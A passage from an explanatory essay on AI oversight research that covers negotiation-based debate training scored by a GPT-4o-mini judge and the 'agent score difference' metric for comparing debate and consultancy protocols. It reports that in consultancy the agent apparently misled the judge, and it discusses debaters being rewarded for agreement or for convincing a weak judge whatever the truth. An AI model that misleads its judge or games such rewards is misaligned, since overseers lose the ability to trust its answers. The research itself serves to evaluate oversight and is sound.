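4. The update makes the better-scoring conversations more likely and the worse ones less likely. It applies to what the model said while negotiating, not to the final write-up.

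GPT-4o-mini acts as moderator in step 1 and as judge in step 2. Its scores follow a rubric for what the researchers call Collective Agency, which includes knowledge, benevolence, the power to act and the capacity for renewal. The debaters must reach agreement to earn any reward, but agreement alone earns them none.

That condition has a strong effect. If seven negotiations each score 4 and one ends without agreement, the comparison in step 3 rewards each of the seven slightly (0.38) and penalizes the failure seven times as strongly (−2.65). A debater that holds out over clause 31 until the turns run out would get the largest penalty, even if it was right. If it gave in instead, it would get whatever score GPT-4o-mini assigns to a confident "yes".

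The rate of agreement rose from about 91% to 97% during training, and the average number of turns needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The lowest score in each group of eight rose from about 1.6 to 3.9. The highest was already close to 5 by the middle of training, so the model mostly learned to avoid poor results.

A different model, GPT-5.2, then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model and of a version trained on the same rubric without negotiation. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a win only if it preferred the same answer both times. When the models sampled their replies with some randomness, the trained model resolved conflicts better than the original in 63% of comparisons and better than the version trained without negotiation in 73%. When each model always chose its most likely next word, the trained model beat the original in 57% of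 comparisons, with a standard deviation of about 10 points over three runs, so that difference could be noise. On open-ended questions, GPT-5.2 judged the version trained without negotiation to be closer to the rubric. The trained model's scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

In one test dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained model recommended guiding the client towards confessing voluntarily, and claimed that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". GPT-5.2, the judge, preferred this answer to the original model's, which it criticised for promising exoneration while leaving too much to the client. The same objection applies to the trained model's answer, because its plan fails if the client refuses. Both sides can accept a plan that avoids the conflict, and in this case the judge rewarded one.

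Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that quicker agreement may mean premature compromise. They also didn't test which part of the method produced the gains, so practice with dilemmas may have mattered more than the negotiation. Since the dilemmas have no right answers, the experiment can't show whether this training makes agreed answers more accurate.

### Does the reward favour the truth?

A training method should make honesty pay better than dishonesty, and judge accuracy doesn't measure that directly. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a protocol in which the judge always believes the AI system. With today's mostly truthful models, the judge would usually be right, although there would be no oversight at all. They therefore propose the agent score difference, the gap between what an agent earns for arguing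 the true answer and what it earns for arguing the false one:

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the judge's probability for the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and *p*(false) is her probability for the false answer after the agent has argued for that. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to one. If *p*(true) is 0.8 and *p*(false) is 0.6, the gap between their natural logarithms is 0.29. If the judge always believes the agent, both are 1 and the gap is zero.

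In a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript in both runs, so *p*(false) is 1 − *p*(true) and the measure is just another way of expressing her accuracy. For example, a judge who assigns 80% probability to the true answer produces a gap of 1.39.

The researchers tested several protocols on 100 school mathematics questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge. They used a version of the score based on squared errors, which runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. A judge who ignored the agent and rewarded it for matching her own view scored 1.24, and a judge who read one argument without asking questions scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which she could question the agent, scored only 0.28 to 0.37, which suggests that the agent used its replies to mislead her. Debate's lead over ignoring the agent is modest, and the questions were easy.

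These results also depend on models prompted to argue for a false answer, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge. Kenton's Alice stopped following such an instruction during training, so prompted models may not behave like a model that has learned to deceive.

Suppose two copies of a model start an agreement-seeking debate with opposite answers and always receive the same reward. The measure compares an agent's average reward on the true side with its average on the false side. Switching sides only exchanges the copies' names, so the gap is zero whether the pair finds the right answer 99% of the time or 1% of the time. With two different debaters, one may have a positive gap, but the other's is then equally negative.

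The zero is partly fair, since the reward in such a debate gives neither side an advantage for starting with the truth. But it also comes partly from forcing the partner to take the opposite side, which an agreement-seeking protocol doesn't do. Suppose instead that the partner opens with its own answer to a yes-or-no question and is right 70% of the time. Both debaters change their answers at Kimi's rates, and each receives a reward of 1 if they agree on the right answer and 0 otherwise. An agent that opens with the right answer then averages 0.91, because the partner often agrees at once, while an agent that opens with the wrong one averages 0.48. Opening with the right answer therefore raises an agent's expected reward, even though both debaters receive the same reward in every debate.

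If the debaters earn the reward for any agreement, the same calculation gives 0.99 for opening with the right answer and 0.98 for opening with the wrong one, a gap of only 0.01. The measure can therefore distinguish a useful cooperative reward from a useless one if the partner is free to choose its own answer. The larger gap still requires someone who can tell which agreements are correct. If that person is a weak judge, the debaters earn the reward for agreements she believes are correct, whether or not they are.
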